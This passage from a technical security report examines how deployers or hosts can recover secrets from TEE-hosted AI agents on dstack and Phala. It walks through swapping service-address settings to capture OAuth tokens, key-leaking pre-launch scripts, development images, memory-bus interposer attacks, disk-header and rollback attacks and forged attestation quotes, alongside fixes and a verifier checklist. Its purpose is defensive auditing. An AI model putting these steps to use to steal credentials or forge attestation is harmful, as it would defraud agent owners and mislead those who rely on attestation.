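| Connected apps | Usually, but the list may omit some | Partly, by testing a token of its own |
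| Passkeys | Yes, by deleting them from the account | Only from the site's list |
| Backup codes | Yes, by generating a new set | Yes, by trying a code from the old set, if it has one |
| Authenticator seed | Yes, by setting up a new one | Yes, by trying a code from the old seed, if it has a copy |
| Trusted devices | Sometimes, all at once | Often not, because the site may not list them |
| App passwords | Yes, by deleting them | Partly, by testing one of its own |
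| Mail forwarding rules | Yes, by deleting them | Only from the mailbox settings |
| Delegated access | Yes, by removing the delegates | Only from the site's list |
| Domain that receives the agent's mail | Only by taking over the registrar account | No, because public records don't show who can log in to the registrar |

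## Deployment settings that leave secrets within the deployer's reach

Before an agent starts, the deployer chooses its settings, such as its API keys, the addresses of the services it uses and the operating system it runs on. Some of these choices can undo a lockout. Even if the agent has trustworthy code and new passwords, the deployer may be able to get the agent's OAuth token by changing one web address.

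### The 2025 audit of dstack

Many of these problems are public because of zkSecurity's audit, which two consultants carried out between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They examined the guest agent, the code for certificates and attestation, the program that sets up a CVM, and the files used to build the operating system. The key service and the dcap-qvl library were outside their scope, but they came across flaws in both.

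They reported 14 findings and rated one high, seven medium, four low and two informational. (Phala's *dstack Security Audit*, a summary for customers, counts only 12.) Eight of them involve settings or the operating-system image:

| Finding | Severity | Response from dstack's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware build that trusts the host | High | Switched to a build that doesn't |
| Anyone can replace the values of settings | Medium | Wrote a security guide and planned a "launch token" |
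| Test key service gives keys to any version | Medium | Extended the documentation |
| Login-prompt programs in the production image | Medium | Hardened the image further |
| qemu-guest-agent in the production image | Medium | Removed it |
| Manifests can name images without a hash | Medium | Agreed to require hashes in the documentation |
| The host can read container logs | Low | Planned to turn this off by default in production |
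| Measurements leave out two configuration files | Low | Explained why they consider this unnecessary |

The firmware finding mattered most for deployers who own the machine. The firmware comes in two builds, and dstack used the one designed for a host with a trusted virtual-machine manager. A verifier can tell the two builds apart because MRTD covers the firmware.

The fixes went into version 0.5.3 of the operating system, but a verifier should now require at least 0.5.6. Version 0.5.4 fixed a disk-encryption flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* describes and the next section covers. After Bluethroat Labs' review in early 2026, Phala told people who run dstack themselves to upgrade to 0.5.6. That review covered how attestation quotes are checked, so it doesn't fill the gap that zkSecurity left around the key service.

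### Swapping the value of a setting

dstack passes settings to the agent as environment variables, which are named values that a program can read when it starts. The manifest lists the permitted names under `allowed_envs`, so the compose hash covers the names but not the values.

The deployer's computer encrypts the values before sending them. It gets the agent's public encryption key from the key service, creates a temporary key pair and builds a file like this:

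```
shared key:  k = X25519(temporary private key, agent's public key)
file:        temporary public key || IV || AES-GCM(k, IV, settings)
```

X25519 lets two parties compute the same secret from each other's public keys, AES-GCM is a cipher, and the IV is a random number. Software in the CVM computes the same k from the agent's environment key and the temporary public key. The host can't read the settings, but the file contains no proof of who wrote it. According to zkSecurity, anyone with access to the host can easily obtain the encryption key and replace the file.

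A host operator who changes the encrypted environment file has to replace all of it, including values they don't know. They could also restore an old file, which would still decrypt because the environment key stays the same.

The deployer has a much easier time, because they know every value and, as with ElizaOS's salt, can change one without a blockchain transaction.

Suppose an agent posts to X through an address it reads from a setting:

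```
Manifest:            allowed_envs: ["X_API_URL"]
Value at launch:     https://api.x.com
Value after a swap:  https://relay.deployer.example
```

The deployer could take the agent's token as follows:

1. Encrypt the new address and submit it. The CVM restarts to load it.
2. Wait for the agent to read its token from the encrypted disk and post again. The request now goes to the deployer's server with the token attached.
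3. Copy the token, forward the request to X and return X's reply to the agent.

If the deployer can set the address the agent uses to reach X, they can point it at their own domain, copy the access token from a request, and forward the request to X. The agent's posts still appear as usual. Encryption doesn't protect the token, because the connection leads to the deployer's domain, for which they can get a valid certificate. The access token soon expires, but if the agent also renews it through this address, the deployer gets the refresh token and any client secret too, and can keep posting as the agent.

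The RTMR3 log has the same compose hash, app identity and key provider before and after the swap, so a fresh quote passes every check.

Letting the deployer set other addresses is just as dangerous. If the deployer can set the mail server's address, the agent will send its mailbox password to whatever server they name. If they can set the language model's address, they can write the model's replies, and so the agent's posts, without any of the agent's credentials.

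### Fixing the values

zkSecurity suggested either signing the encrypted settings or having the application check them. A signature would stop the host operator from making up new values. It does nothing against a deployer who holds the signing key.

The launch token has the same weakness. The CVM starts only with a token that matches the hash in the manifest. Phala acknowledges that Phala Cloud and the machine's operator can read the token, and that the token protects only against parties who know the public manifest. The deployer can set a new token at any time.

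The developer can defend against a deployer by leaving them no dangerous value to change. If the developer writes service addresses into the agent's code or into the compose file, the part of the manifest that describes the containers, the compose hash covers them. If an address has to remain a setting, the agent can accept only addresses from a fixed list. The agent can also add a hash of its non-secret settings to RTMR3 before it loads any credentials, so that a verifier can see which values it started with.

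Phala tells customers never to put secrets in the compose file. The hash covers a password written there, but anyone who checks the hash needs the file and can read the password.

Some settings are unsafe to permit however the agent uses them, because dstack also passes permitted settings to the container startup script, which runs as root, the Linux administrator. zkSecurity warns verifiers about `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load an extra library into each program, as well as `PATH`, `BASH_ENV` and any name beginning with `DOCKER_` or `COMPOSE_`. The host can't add these settings itself, because the CVM discards any that aren't on the manifest's list. A dishonest deployer can put them on the list before launch, but a verifier can see them there.

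A deployer can bypass a safer manifest if the key service still accepts the old one. According to Phala, rolling back to an earlier version restores that version's compose file but keeps the current settings. This stops a rollback from bringing back a replaced password, but it also means a deployer can return to a manifest that takes its service addresses from settings and supply any addresses they want.

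### Pre-launch scripts

A manifest can include a pre-launch script, which dstack runs as root after the CVM has received its keys but before the agent's containers start. zkSecurity found that dstack saves these keys in `/dstack/.appkeys.json`. They include the disk key and the application key from which all the agent's wallet keys are derived. A script that sends this file to the deployer ends the lockout.

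The compose hash covers the script, so a verifier can read the script in the manifest and confirm that the CVM ran it. Phala Cloud adds a default script if the deployer doesn't supply one. Phala says the current version is 0.0.14, but older agents keep the version they started with, so the verifier should compare the script's text with the published version instead of relying on a label.

If the deployer supplies credentials for Amazon's container registry, the default script installs Amazon's command-line program in the CVM. The manifest's image hashes don't cover that program, and a tampered copy could read the same key file. The simplest fix is to leave the Amazon settings out of `allowed_envs`.

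Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the company found a flaw in its cloud API that allowed unauthorised changes to some CVMs. An attacker used the flaw to install a malicious pre-launch script that may have read customers' decrypted settings. Phala patched the flaw and told affected customers to replace their CVMs and change the secrets in their settings.

Onchain KMS should limit an attack like this, because the new script changes the compose hash and only the contract's owner can approve the new hash. It doesn't protect against a deployer who owns the contract. The incident is also a reason to replace an agent's passwords inside the enclave, so that a thief who reads the original passwords in the settings can't log in with them.

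### Root passwords, SSH keys and development images

The default script accepts three settings that give administrator access. `DSTACK_ROOT_PASSWORD` sets the root password, and `DSTACK_ROOT_PUBLIC_KEY` and `DSTACK_AUTHORIZED_KEYS` install keys for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux machine. The script removes all three from the environment after applying them, so the agent's code can't detect them by looking at its settings.

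Whether they let the deployer in depends on the operating-system image. Phala's *Debug Application* distinguishes production images, named `dstack-<version>`, from development images, named `dstack-dev-<version>`.

| Image | SSH login with a key | SSH login with a password |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No | No |
| Development, version 0.5.6 or later | Yes | No |
| Development, earlier versions | Yes | Apparently yes |

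On a production image, the script can still set a root password, but the image has no SSH server to accept it. In 2025 the remaining danger was the virtual machine's serial console, a text connection that the host controls. zkSecurity found two programs in the production image that can create a login prompt there. Neither was running, and the auditors knew of no direct way for the host to start one. A deployer who owned the machine and found a way could have logged in with a root password they had chosen in advance.

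On a development image, the deployer has full access and can read the agent's keys without needing the three settings. According to Phala, Phala Cloud automatically adds every SSH key saved in a customer's account to each new CVM. Phala's API delivers these keys through the user configuration file, which the measurements don't cover.

A verifier can't see the SSH keys, but it can recognise a development image because the image has a different root filesystem, and RTMR2 covers the filesystem's hash. The debug flag doesn't help, because a development image can run with the flag set to zero.

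Phala advises customers to switch to a production image when they finish debugging, but this may not lock the deployer out. If the app identity stays the same, so do the wallet keys, and a deployer who copied them during debugging still has them.

A deployer could also switch the agent from a production image to a development image, or start a second copy on a development image while the production copy keeps running. If KmsAuth, the contract that approves operating systems, lists a development image, the deployer can start the approved manifest on that image, log in and copy the keys without adding anything to the agent's contract. Phala's API has its own rules for moving between development and production images, but a verifier can't check that it enforces them. It's better to compute the hashes of the development images and look them up with `allowedOsImages`. Phala Cloud offers these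 images to customers, so the list may include them.

### Containers that can read the whole machine

A deployer can still get remote access on a production image by adding a container that provides it. Phala's *Webshell* explains how to add a service that opens a command line in a web browser. It notes that on production images the service can't reach an SSH server, but its user can still view and edit the CVM's files through the `/host` folder. Those files probably include `/dstack/.appkeys.json`. The Jupyter notebook in zkSecurity's example manifest has the same access.

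These containers appear in the manifest, so a verifier can reject them. A monitoring container in Phala's production checklist is a less obvious risk. It reports figures such as memory use and mounts the entire filesystem as read-only. The original image is harmless if it isn't malicious, but replacing it with a malicious one could expose the agent's wallet, because stealing the keys requires only read access.

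A container with access to Docker's control socket is similarly dangerous, because it can usually start another container that mounts any folder on the host. The developer should give each container only the folders it needs. If the agent needs monitoring, a program that measures only its own container is safer.

### Letting the deployer choose the image later

If a manifest names an image only as "latest", whoever controls the registry account, often the deployer, can replace the image without changing the compose hash.

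zkSecurity points out that an attacker can combine this with a settings swap. The registry's username and password are themselves settings, so a deployer could change them without affecting the hash. The host also supplies a registry address in a file that the measurements leave out. If the manifest identifies the image by its SHA-256 hash, neither trick works, because Docker rejects an image with the wrong contents.

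Settings can also fill in other parts of the manifest. Phala allows customers to refer to a setting as `${KEY}` anywhere in the compose file, and gives the `command:` line as an example. A deployer could write this:

```
image:    ${AGENT_IMAGE}
command:  ${AGENT_COMMAND}
```

The compose hash covers these two lines before Docker substitutes the values, so the deployer can change both the program and its instructions at any restart without changing the hash. A verifier who looks only for the word "latest" would miss this. It's safest to reject any manifest that uses `${...}` outside the list of environment variables passed to a container.

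Phala's developers agreed in 2025 that their documentation and official examples should require image hashes for production. Phala's *Configuration Reference* recommends hashes and shows the format, but its complete examples still use the `latest` tag without one. One of those examples is for the key service, so copying it would make it possible for someone to replace the software that holds the root keys.

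### Logs

Docker logs whatever a container prints, and by default dstack lets the host read those logs. TEE_HEE printed its credentials to a log on purpose, but a program can also print a secret by accident. An error message from a failed login might include the whole request, including the new password.

Phala Cloud makes logs public unless the deployer turns this off, so a log message containing a secret could reach strangers as well as the deployer. The manifest's `public_logs` field shows which option the deployer chose, and the compose hash covers this field.

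Even with public logs off, the deployer may receive a copy of the logs. Phala recommends that customers with private logs use a log viewer or forward the logs to an outside service, where the deployer would normally own the account. A verifier should check the manifest for containers that show or forward logs, and read the agent's code to see what it prints. The start-up script's output also goes to the virtual console, which the host can probably read regardless of the `public_logs` setting, so a pre-launch script shouldn't print secrets.

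The best fix is to change the code so that it removes passwords and tokens from every message before printing it, and records only whether each step of a takeover succeeded.

### Files and devices from the host

The host gives each CVM five configuration files. zkSecurity found that RTMR3 covers two of them, the manifest and the file with the app and instance identities. The encrypted settings are the third. The other two have no protection against changes:

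- `.sys-config.json` contains the addresses of the key service, the gateway for web traffic, Intel's certificate data and the container registry. The host operator could use it to send the agent to a different key service, but the key-provider entry in RTMR3 would reveal this.
- `.user-config` contains whatever the application's developer wants. If the agent reads a service address or a list of trusted administrators from it, the deployer or the host operator can change that information without altering the quote.

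zkSecurity recommended measuring both files. The developers disagreed and documented their reasons. For an agent that ignores `.user-config`, leaving it out of the measurements probably makes little difference. A verifier has to read the agent's code to find out.

The host also chooses the virtual machine's devices. The production image that zkSecurity examined included qemu-guest-agent, a program that lets the host read files and run commands inside a virtual machine. The program started automatically if the host attached a particular virtual device.

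Attaching the device at launch changed the measurements, and attaching it later failed because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) had no slot that accepted new devices while running. The auditors called this barrier brittle, since a small change to the standard configuration would have added such a slot and let the host take over the CVM without changing the measurements. A verifier can avoid the problem by accepting only images built after the fix.

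### A key service that accepts any version

dstack's introductory instructions set up a test key service on the developer's own machine. zkSecurity found that it has no rules about updates and gives an application its original keys whatever the compose hash is. A deployer could use it like this:

1. Start the honest agent and let it create its wallet from the service's keys.
2. Add a pre-launch script that prints the keys, and restart.
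3. Put the original manifest back and restart again.

During step 2, RTMR3 contains a different compose hash, but the test service doesn't check it. After step 3, a quote contains the original hash again. The service doesn't use a blockchain, so there is no on-chain record of the change.

The only lasting sign is the key-provider entry in RTMR3, so a verifier should reject an agent whose entry doesn't belong to a key service with known rules. Adding rules later doesn't secure such an agent, because the deployer may already have the keys. The agent needs a new wallet with keys from another service.

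### ElizaOS and the simulator

ElizaOS has a `TEE_MODE` setting with three values, `LOCAL`, `DOCKER` and `PRODUCTION`. An optional setting, `DSTACK_SIMULATOR_ENDPOINT`, gives the address of a simulator, a program that answers requests for keys and quotes so that developers can test an agent on a computer without TDX hardware.

A wallet key generated in a simulator isn't secret from the deployer, because whoever runs the simulator can read its memory. ElizaOS doesn't document whether each copy of the simulator creates its own application key or all copies share one. If they share one, only the agent's `WALLET_SECRET_SALT` keeps other people who download the simulator from computing the wallet key. It's prudent to assume that anyone can reproduce a simulator's keys and never to send money to a simulator-generated address.

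If the whole agent runs in a simulator on an ordinary computer, the usual attestation checks detect it. A quote that the simulator makes up fails the signature check, and a replayed genuine quote has report data that doesn't match the agent's wallet.

If the manifest of an agent in a genuine CVM permits `TEE_MODE` and `DSTACK_SIMULATOR_ENDPOINT`, the deployer might be able to direct the agent to a simulator on their own computer. The wallet key would then come from the deployer, but the CVM would still produce valid quotes with the approved compose hash, which could mislead anyone who checks them.

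If the agent then gets its wallet's quote from the simulator, no genuine quote contains the wallet's public key. If another part of the program gets the quote from the real guest agent, the quote looks right, and a verifier can detect the problem only from the wallet key's lack of a signature chain from the key service. A developer can avoid this by hard-coding production mode and leaving both names out of `allowed_envs`.

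### A checklist for outsiders

A verifier needs the quote, the event log and the manifest. Phala's API returns attestation data only for running CVMs whose deployers chose to make it public, so a deployer can refuse to be checked. An agent that doesn't publish this material gives no evidence of a lockout, whatever other safeguards it claims. dstack lists three tools for checking the quote (the dstack-verifier program, the dcap-qvl library and a website called the Trust Center), but a verifier still needs to read the manifest.

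| What an outsider can check | What they still have to take on trust |
|---|---|
| MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 match a production image, version 0.5.6 or later, and the debug byte is zero | That the deployer never ran this app identity on a development image |
| KmsAuth doesn't list any development image | That its owner never listed one before, unless the verifier also reads the contract's history |
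| The key-provider entry belongs to a key service that enforces rules | That the service's code is sound, since zkSecurity didn't audit it |
| `allowed_envs` contains no service addresses, wallet keys, simulator settings, root-access settings or names such as `LD_PRELOAD` | The values of the settings that remain |
| The manifest identifies every image by its hash and uses `${...}` only to pass environment variables | That the published source code produced those images, unless anyone can rebuild them |
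| The pre-launch script matches a published version or is short enough to read | That programs the script downloads are genuine |
| No container offers a command line, mounts the whole filesystem or has Docker's control socket | That an attacker can't break into the containers that remain |
| `public_logs` is false, and no container forwards logs | That the agent never prints a secret, unless someone has read its code |
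| The agent's source code doesn't read `.user-config` | The file's contents, if the code does read it |
| Every earlier manifest that the agent's contract approved also passes these checks | Under Cloud KMS, which earlier manifests received the keys |

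## Recovering secrets by attacking the hardware or the stored disk

An agent with trustworthy code, safe settings and new passwords can still lose its secrets if somebody attacks the machine it runs on. The cheapest attacks need only minutes of physical access. A deployer who runs dstack on their own server can open the machine at any time and repeat an attack as often as necessary, but one who rents from a cloud company needs help from somebody who works there to reach the machine.

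Reading an enclave's memory exposes one agent's secrets, such as its passwords and application key. An attacker who extracts a machine's attestation key can also produce valid quotes for software that isn't running in an enclave, which makes the quotes unreliable as evidence.

### Attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. In a memory-bus attack, somebody puts an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a module, where it can record or alter the encrypted traffic.

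*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the 2025 attacks largely to how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and work out the secrets behind them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call this a step back from Intel's SGX for PCs. Intel made the change so that SGX could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

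| Attack | Processors | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | dstack or Phala among the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on 3rd Gen Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Yes, Phala's older SGX network |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Data from protected memory | None reported |
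| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key on Intel, an application's signing key on AMD | Yes, dstack |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and a forged launch measurement | None reported |

Intel (2025) is the source for the Xeon generations. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, is the source for its cost. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap.

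TEE.fail matters most for agents on dstack. Chuang and colleagues extracted the device-specific key that certifies the Quoting Enclave's key. They could then certify their own signing key and use it to sign quotes for any software. The machine had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", so a verifier who checks patch levels would have accepted it. Checking the Quoting Enclave's identity, as Phala's library has done since early 2026, doesn't help, because the stolen key also signs the statement of that identity. Chuang and colleagues report being able to break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack. In two dstack applications, one for Jupyter notebooks and one for a language model, they ran the work outside any enclave and still passed attestation, including NVIDIA's separate check of the graphics processor.

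*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. It also reports that a blockchain-based verifier from the company Automata accepted a forged attestation quote with nonsensical measurements, and that projects including ElizaOS rely on that verifier.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that discards selected writes, so that the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't detect this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this attack to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. The victim kept running with its attestation status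 unchanged, so a later check of the debug flag would not reveal the attack.

They also gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one. TDX's stricter memory-protection mode blocks the attack on other people's machines but doesn't stop this forgery. On dstack, the launch measurement (MRTD) covers only the firmware, but forging it is enough for an attacker, because the modified firmware could then start a modified system and write an honest agent's values into RTMR0 to RTMR3.

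Neither chip maker plans to fix the 2025 attacks. Intel treats physical interposers as out of scope and, according to Chuang and colleagues, says no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors. AMD also rules out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Phala (2025) first responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail broke TDX four weeks later. Phala also said that WireTap had no impact on its network because a restricted group of nodes held the master key. Secret Network, another target, reported that the researchers had extracted sensitive data in their attacks on four networks, including Phala's. Both accounts could be true if the data came from ordinary machines rather than the nodes with the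 master key.

### From a forged quote to the agent's keys

A deployer who can forge a quote doesn't need physical access to the agent's own machine. Even if the honest agent runs in a guarded data centre, the deployer could buy a TDX server, extract its attestation key at home and forge a quote with the honest agent's measurements and app identity. They could then present the quote to the key service and ask for the agent's keys.

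If the service accepts the quote, it releases the application key, from which the deployer can compute every derived wallet key and password. The agent's contract shows no new approval, because the compose hash in the quote is already approved, and the honest agent keeps posting. So renting a machine protects an agent only if the key service or the agent's contract also rejects machines that the deployer could physically possess.

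An attacker could also target the key service. According to the Ritual engineer's overview, researchers in the WireTap demonstrations used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received the seed from which its secrets are derived. A dstack key service that admitted new nodes based only on their measurements could leak its root keys in the same way, exposing the keys of every agent it serves.

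### Attacks that need only software

A host operator may be able to attack AMD processors without opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret behind a chip's attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. In *Mior* (2026), a malicious host changes how the processor's security component reaches memory, which leaves important protections switched off. The host can then read and modify a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software on the host uses traces left in the processor's cache to recover data from confidential VMs.

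These attacks require control of the host. A deployer who owns the server can use them, as can a dishonest cloud employee working remotely, but a deployer who rents one virtual machine usually can't.

None of the three affects Intel TDX, which most dstack agents use. But Zhou and colleagues designed dstack to let applications move between manufacturers' hardware. If a key service accepts both Intel and AMD machines for the same agent, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to forge.

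### Disk headers that turn encryption off

A dishonest host can also attack the agent's disk, which it stores and can rewrite at any time. dstack encrypts the disk with LUKS2, a standard Linux format designed for laptops and servers whose owners trust the computer but worry about theft. The disk begins with a header that names the cipher. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) found that eight systems, including dstack, trusted this header too much.

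LUKS2 allowed a "null cipher", which leaves data unchanged. A host could write a header that selected it, and the virtual machine would open the disk without an error and save its secrets unencrypted. Tenable, a security company, notes in *CVE-2025-59054* that the host could also put data of its choice on the disk.

An agent is most vulnerable when it first starts. A deployer who controls the host could supply a disk with a manipulated header, let the software take over the mailbox and the X account, and read both new passwords from the disk. The attestation quote would look normal because the measurements don't cover the disk header. Changing the header later would expose only what the agent wrote from then on, because the null cipher can't decrypt data already on the disk. A derived wallet key would stay secret as long as the agent never saved it to the disk.

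dstack's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.4 by checking the header's contents before opening the disk. Flashbots fixed its own system with a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that detects any change to the header. Trail of Bits prefers this method where compatibility with older disks allows it. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and it advises verifiers to reject versions without the patch. An agent that changed its passwords on an older version should change them again after updating, since the update can't take back a password the host has already read.

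### Restoring an old disk

Even with a sound header, a host can copy the encrypted disk and put the copy back later, which is called rollback. The host can't read the old disk, but the virtual machine can, because dstack derives the same disk key each time.

Red Hat (2026) warns that with Linux's default settings, a host can restore old disk data in pieces as small as 16 bytes. Authenticated encryption detects data the host has invented, but it doesn't stop this attack because the old data still has valid authentication tags. Red Hat knew of no good remedy in Linux as of May 2026.

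Suppose an agent keeps a random X password on its disk, and its deployer is also the host operator:

1. On Monday the password is P1, and the deployer copies the disk.
2. On Tuesday the agent accidentally prints P1 in a log that the deployer can read. It notices the mistake and changes the password to P2.
3. On Wednesday the deployer restores Monday's disk and restarts the agent.

The agent now tries to log in with P1, and X rejects it. The deployer can't log in either, since X accepts only P2. If the agent's recovery code requests a reset through the mailbox and sets a new random password, the deployer gains nothing. If it instead resets the password to the one on the agent's disk, the deployer can log in with P1. But if the agent had also changed its mailbox password on Tuesday, it can't read the reset message. With a provider such as Cock.li, which offers no account recovery, it would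 then lose both accounts permanently, though a deployer who had kept Tuesday's disk could demand payment for restoring it.

Other saved data can be more dangerous than an old password:

| What the disk records | What restoring an old copy may do |
|---|---|
| Whether the takeover is complete | The agent accepts setup commands from the deployer again |
| How much the agent has spent today | The agent can spend its daily limit a second time |
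| The counter used to derive a password | The next password change repeats an earlier password |

The attack in the first row could break a lockout completely. If the agent signs test transactions for the deployer during setup and keeps the same derived wallet afterward, an old disk would let the deployer request a transaction that empties the wallet.

### How a monotonic counter helps

A monotonic counter is a number that can only increase, kept somewhere the host can't reset it. The agent stores the counter's value with its saved data and refuses to start from data with an older value. To change a password safely, it works in this order:

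```
1. Save the old and new passwords in a new copy, numbered 8
2. Raise the counter from 7 to 8 and record a hash of copy 8 with it
3. Submit the new password to X
4. Delete copy 7
```

If the machine crashes after step 1, the counter still points to copy 7, which contains the password that X accepts. If it crashes after step 2, the agent starts from copy 8 and tries both passwords. The hash matters because a host could cause repeated crashes and collect several different copies numbered 8.

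In the earlier example, the number on Monday's disk would be lower than the counter's, so the agent would refuse to start from it. The deployer could still keep the agent offline by withholding the current disk, but could no longer make it act on old data.

The counter could be in a smart contract that accepts increases only from the agent's key and has no owner who can reset it. Each increase costs a blockchain fee, so it makes sense to use the counter for password changes but not for every post. The host might show the agent an old view of the blockchain. To prevent this, the agent can send the contract a new random number when it starts, wait for a block that includes it, and read the counter from that block or a later one. The agent has to verify the blocks itself, because the host could otherwise invent them.

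Developers probably have to build this themselves. Phala's threat model lists four risks that dstack doesn't fully mitigate, and none is a rollback or memory-bus attack. The closest entry covers attacks such as Spectre, for which Phala recommends firmware updates, but these don't fix weaknesses in the memory bus.

### Lists of trusted machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. A quote signed with a stolen key still identifies the machine the key came from, so a device allowlist blocks a deployer who attacks a server at home. But on dstack, a deployer who owns the agent's contract can add their own server to the allowlist, so a verifier should check who can change the list and which machines it has ever included.

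A list of approved machines doesn't protect against an attack on a machine that is on it. A technician who extracts its attestation key in the data centre can forge quotes elsewhere, and those quotes will carry an approved identity.

### Proof of a machine's location

An ordinary TDX quote doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer points out, for example, that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

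*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two ways to supply the missing evidence. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a hosting company signs a statement that a machine's identifier belongs to its inventory, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the quote. Flashbots' design, DCEA, also links the quote to a security chip (TPM) controlled by the hosting company and checks the host's software. DCEA is harder to install but should make a stolen key harder to use elsewhere.

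Both depend on the company's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that if a dishonest employee removes a machine from the building, the machine can keep passing the check until the endorsement expires or the company updates its inventory. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery as a risk. A machine could arrive at a guarded data centre with an interposer already inside.

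Phala, Secret Network and others launched a consortium called Proof of Cloud after TEE.fail. Phala (2025) said that anyone could use it to confirm a server's location, and that there was "no feasible path" for the attack on its own machines because they are in guarded facilities. That argument is fair for an outsider with an interposer, but it doesn't cover an employee who helps a deployer. According to the Ritual engineer's overview, the system was less advanced than Phala's description suggests. In 2026 it still relied on people confirming in person who controlled each machine, and the public couldn't search its register.

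### Revocation and split root keys

Intel can revoke a machine's certificate, after which a careful verifier rejects its quotes. A hosting company that uses Intel's ownership endorsements can also reset a machine to give it a new identifier, so that endorsements for the old one stop working. Both measures depend on someone learning of the theft. KU Leuven's researchers say an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and a deployer who owns the server has no reason to report it. Revocation also doesn't take back keys that an attacker has already obtained with a forged quote.

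Phala plans to split the root key among several key-service nodes, which would protect against an attack on one of them. An attacker with a forged quote for the agent could still obtain its application key, because the nodes would accept the quote and compute the key together, as they would for the real agent.

### Changing keys after a theft

Zhou and Yin designed their key service assuming that attackers would sometimes break enclaves. Keys would change regularly and the agent would delete each old key after use, so a thief who read its memory couldn't decrypt data from earlier periods. Phala's key formulas don't include these regular changes.

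As with a root rotation, a new wallet key protects only money at the new address. Suppose the agent keeps 10 ETH at the address derived from `wallet/ethereum`, and the deployer has copied the private key for that address from the agent's memory. The agent switches to `wallet/ethereum/2` and gets a new key and address. The deployer can't compute the new key from the old one, but Ethereum still accepts the old key, so the deployer can take the 10 ETH until the agent moves it.

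If the deployer copied the application key instead, they can derive the new wallet key too, so the agent needs a new app identity or a key generated independently of the key service. A smart-contract account is easier to secure again because the agent may be able to replace the approved signer without moving any assets, but the deployer could use the stolen key to replace the signer first.

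## Evidence that a rotation took place

When an agent's software changes the password on an X account, X records the change in a private database. Followers can't read that database, and the agent's profile looks the same before and after. A verifier must therefore rely on indirect evidence, mostly records that the enclave's software made at the time.

### The account-name quote

TEE_HEE's software puts the name of its X account in the report data of a quote, and requests that quote only after resetting the password. Nous Research concludes that a quote with this name can exist only once the agent has exclusive control of the account. That conclusion needs five premises:

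1. A genuine enclave produced the quote while running the published program.
2. The program can reach the quote request only by successfully changing the password.
3. The website that accepted the new password was really X.
4. The program had already closed every other way into the account.
5. Nothing else in the enclave could have requested a quote with the same report data.

The checks for a wallet quote cover the first premise. The other four depend on details of the program and its settings that no signature can prove.

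### Reaching the quote request only after success

A program can easily run past a failure, as this one does:

```
try:
    change_password(old, new)
except Timeout:
    log("no reply from X, continuing")
request_quote("tee_hee_he")
```

Developers write code like this so that one slow page doesn't stop everything. But a deployer who controls the network can cause the timeout by blocking the connection to X. The enclave then produces a valid quote while the old password still works.

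To rule this out, a verifier should trace backward from every quote request in the source code, paying particular attention to error handlers and test modes. The program should also run its test logins with the new and old passwords before it requests the quote.

Marlin's software takes the account's username from a settings file, but it's safer to read the name from X after logging in with the new password. If a program changed the password of whatever account the deployer's credentials opened, but copied the name for the quote from a separate setting, the deployer could have it take over a throwaway account and produce a quote naming a famous one. The program should also record the account's numeric ID, because X users can change their names, and somebody else might then register the old one.

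### Contacting the real X

The host operator carries all the enclave's traffic and can send a request for x.com to the deployer's server. TLS defends against this. Before the browser sends a password, the server must present a certificate for x.com from an authority the browser trusts, and prove it holds the matching private key. The deployer's server can't do this, so the browser refuses to continue. The host operator can still block the connection, but can't read or alter what passes through it.

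*Verifying TEE Applications* lists DNS hijacking and man-in-the-middle attacks among the threats dstack addresses, and relies on certificate checks to stop them. Those checks protect people who connect to the agent. When the agent connects to X, the protection comes from the browser in the agent's container, which the developer chose and configured. It can fail in several ways:

- The container image or a start-up script adds the deployer's own certificate authority to the trusted list.
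- The program starts Chromium with `--ignore-certificate-errors`, an option that developers use for testing.
- The browser runs on a hosted service outside the enclave, so the encrypted connection ends there.
- The host sets the enclave's clock back, and the browser accepts an expired x.com certificate whose private key somebody has stolen.

A public authority could also issue a false certificate for x.com, although public logs of certificates make this hard to hide.

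A deployer who gets past the certificate check can use their own server to relay every page between the enclave and the real X, and copy the new password on the way. X accepts the change, the old password stops working and the program's test logins succeed. The enclave's quote is then genuine even though the deployer has the new password.

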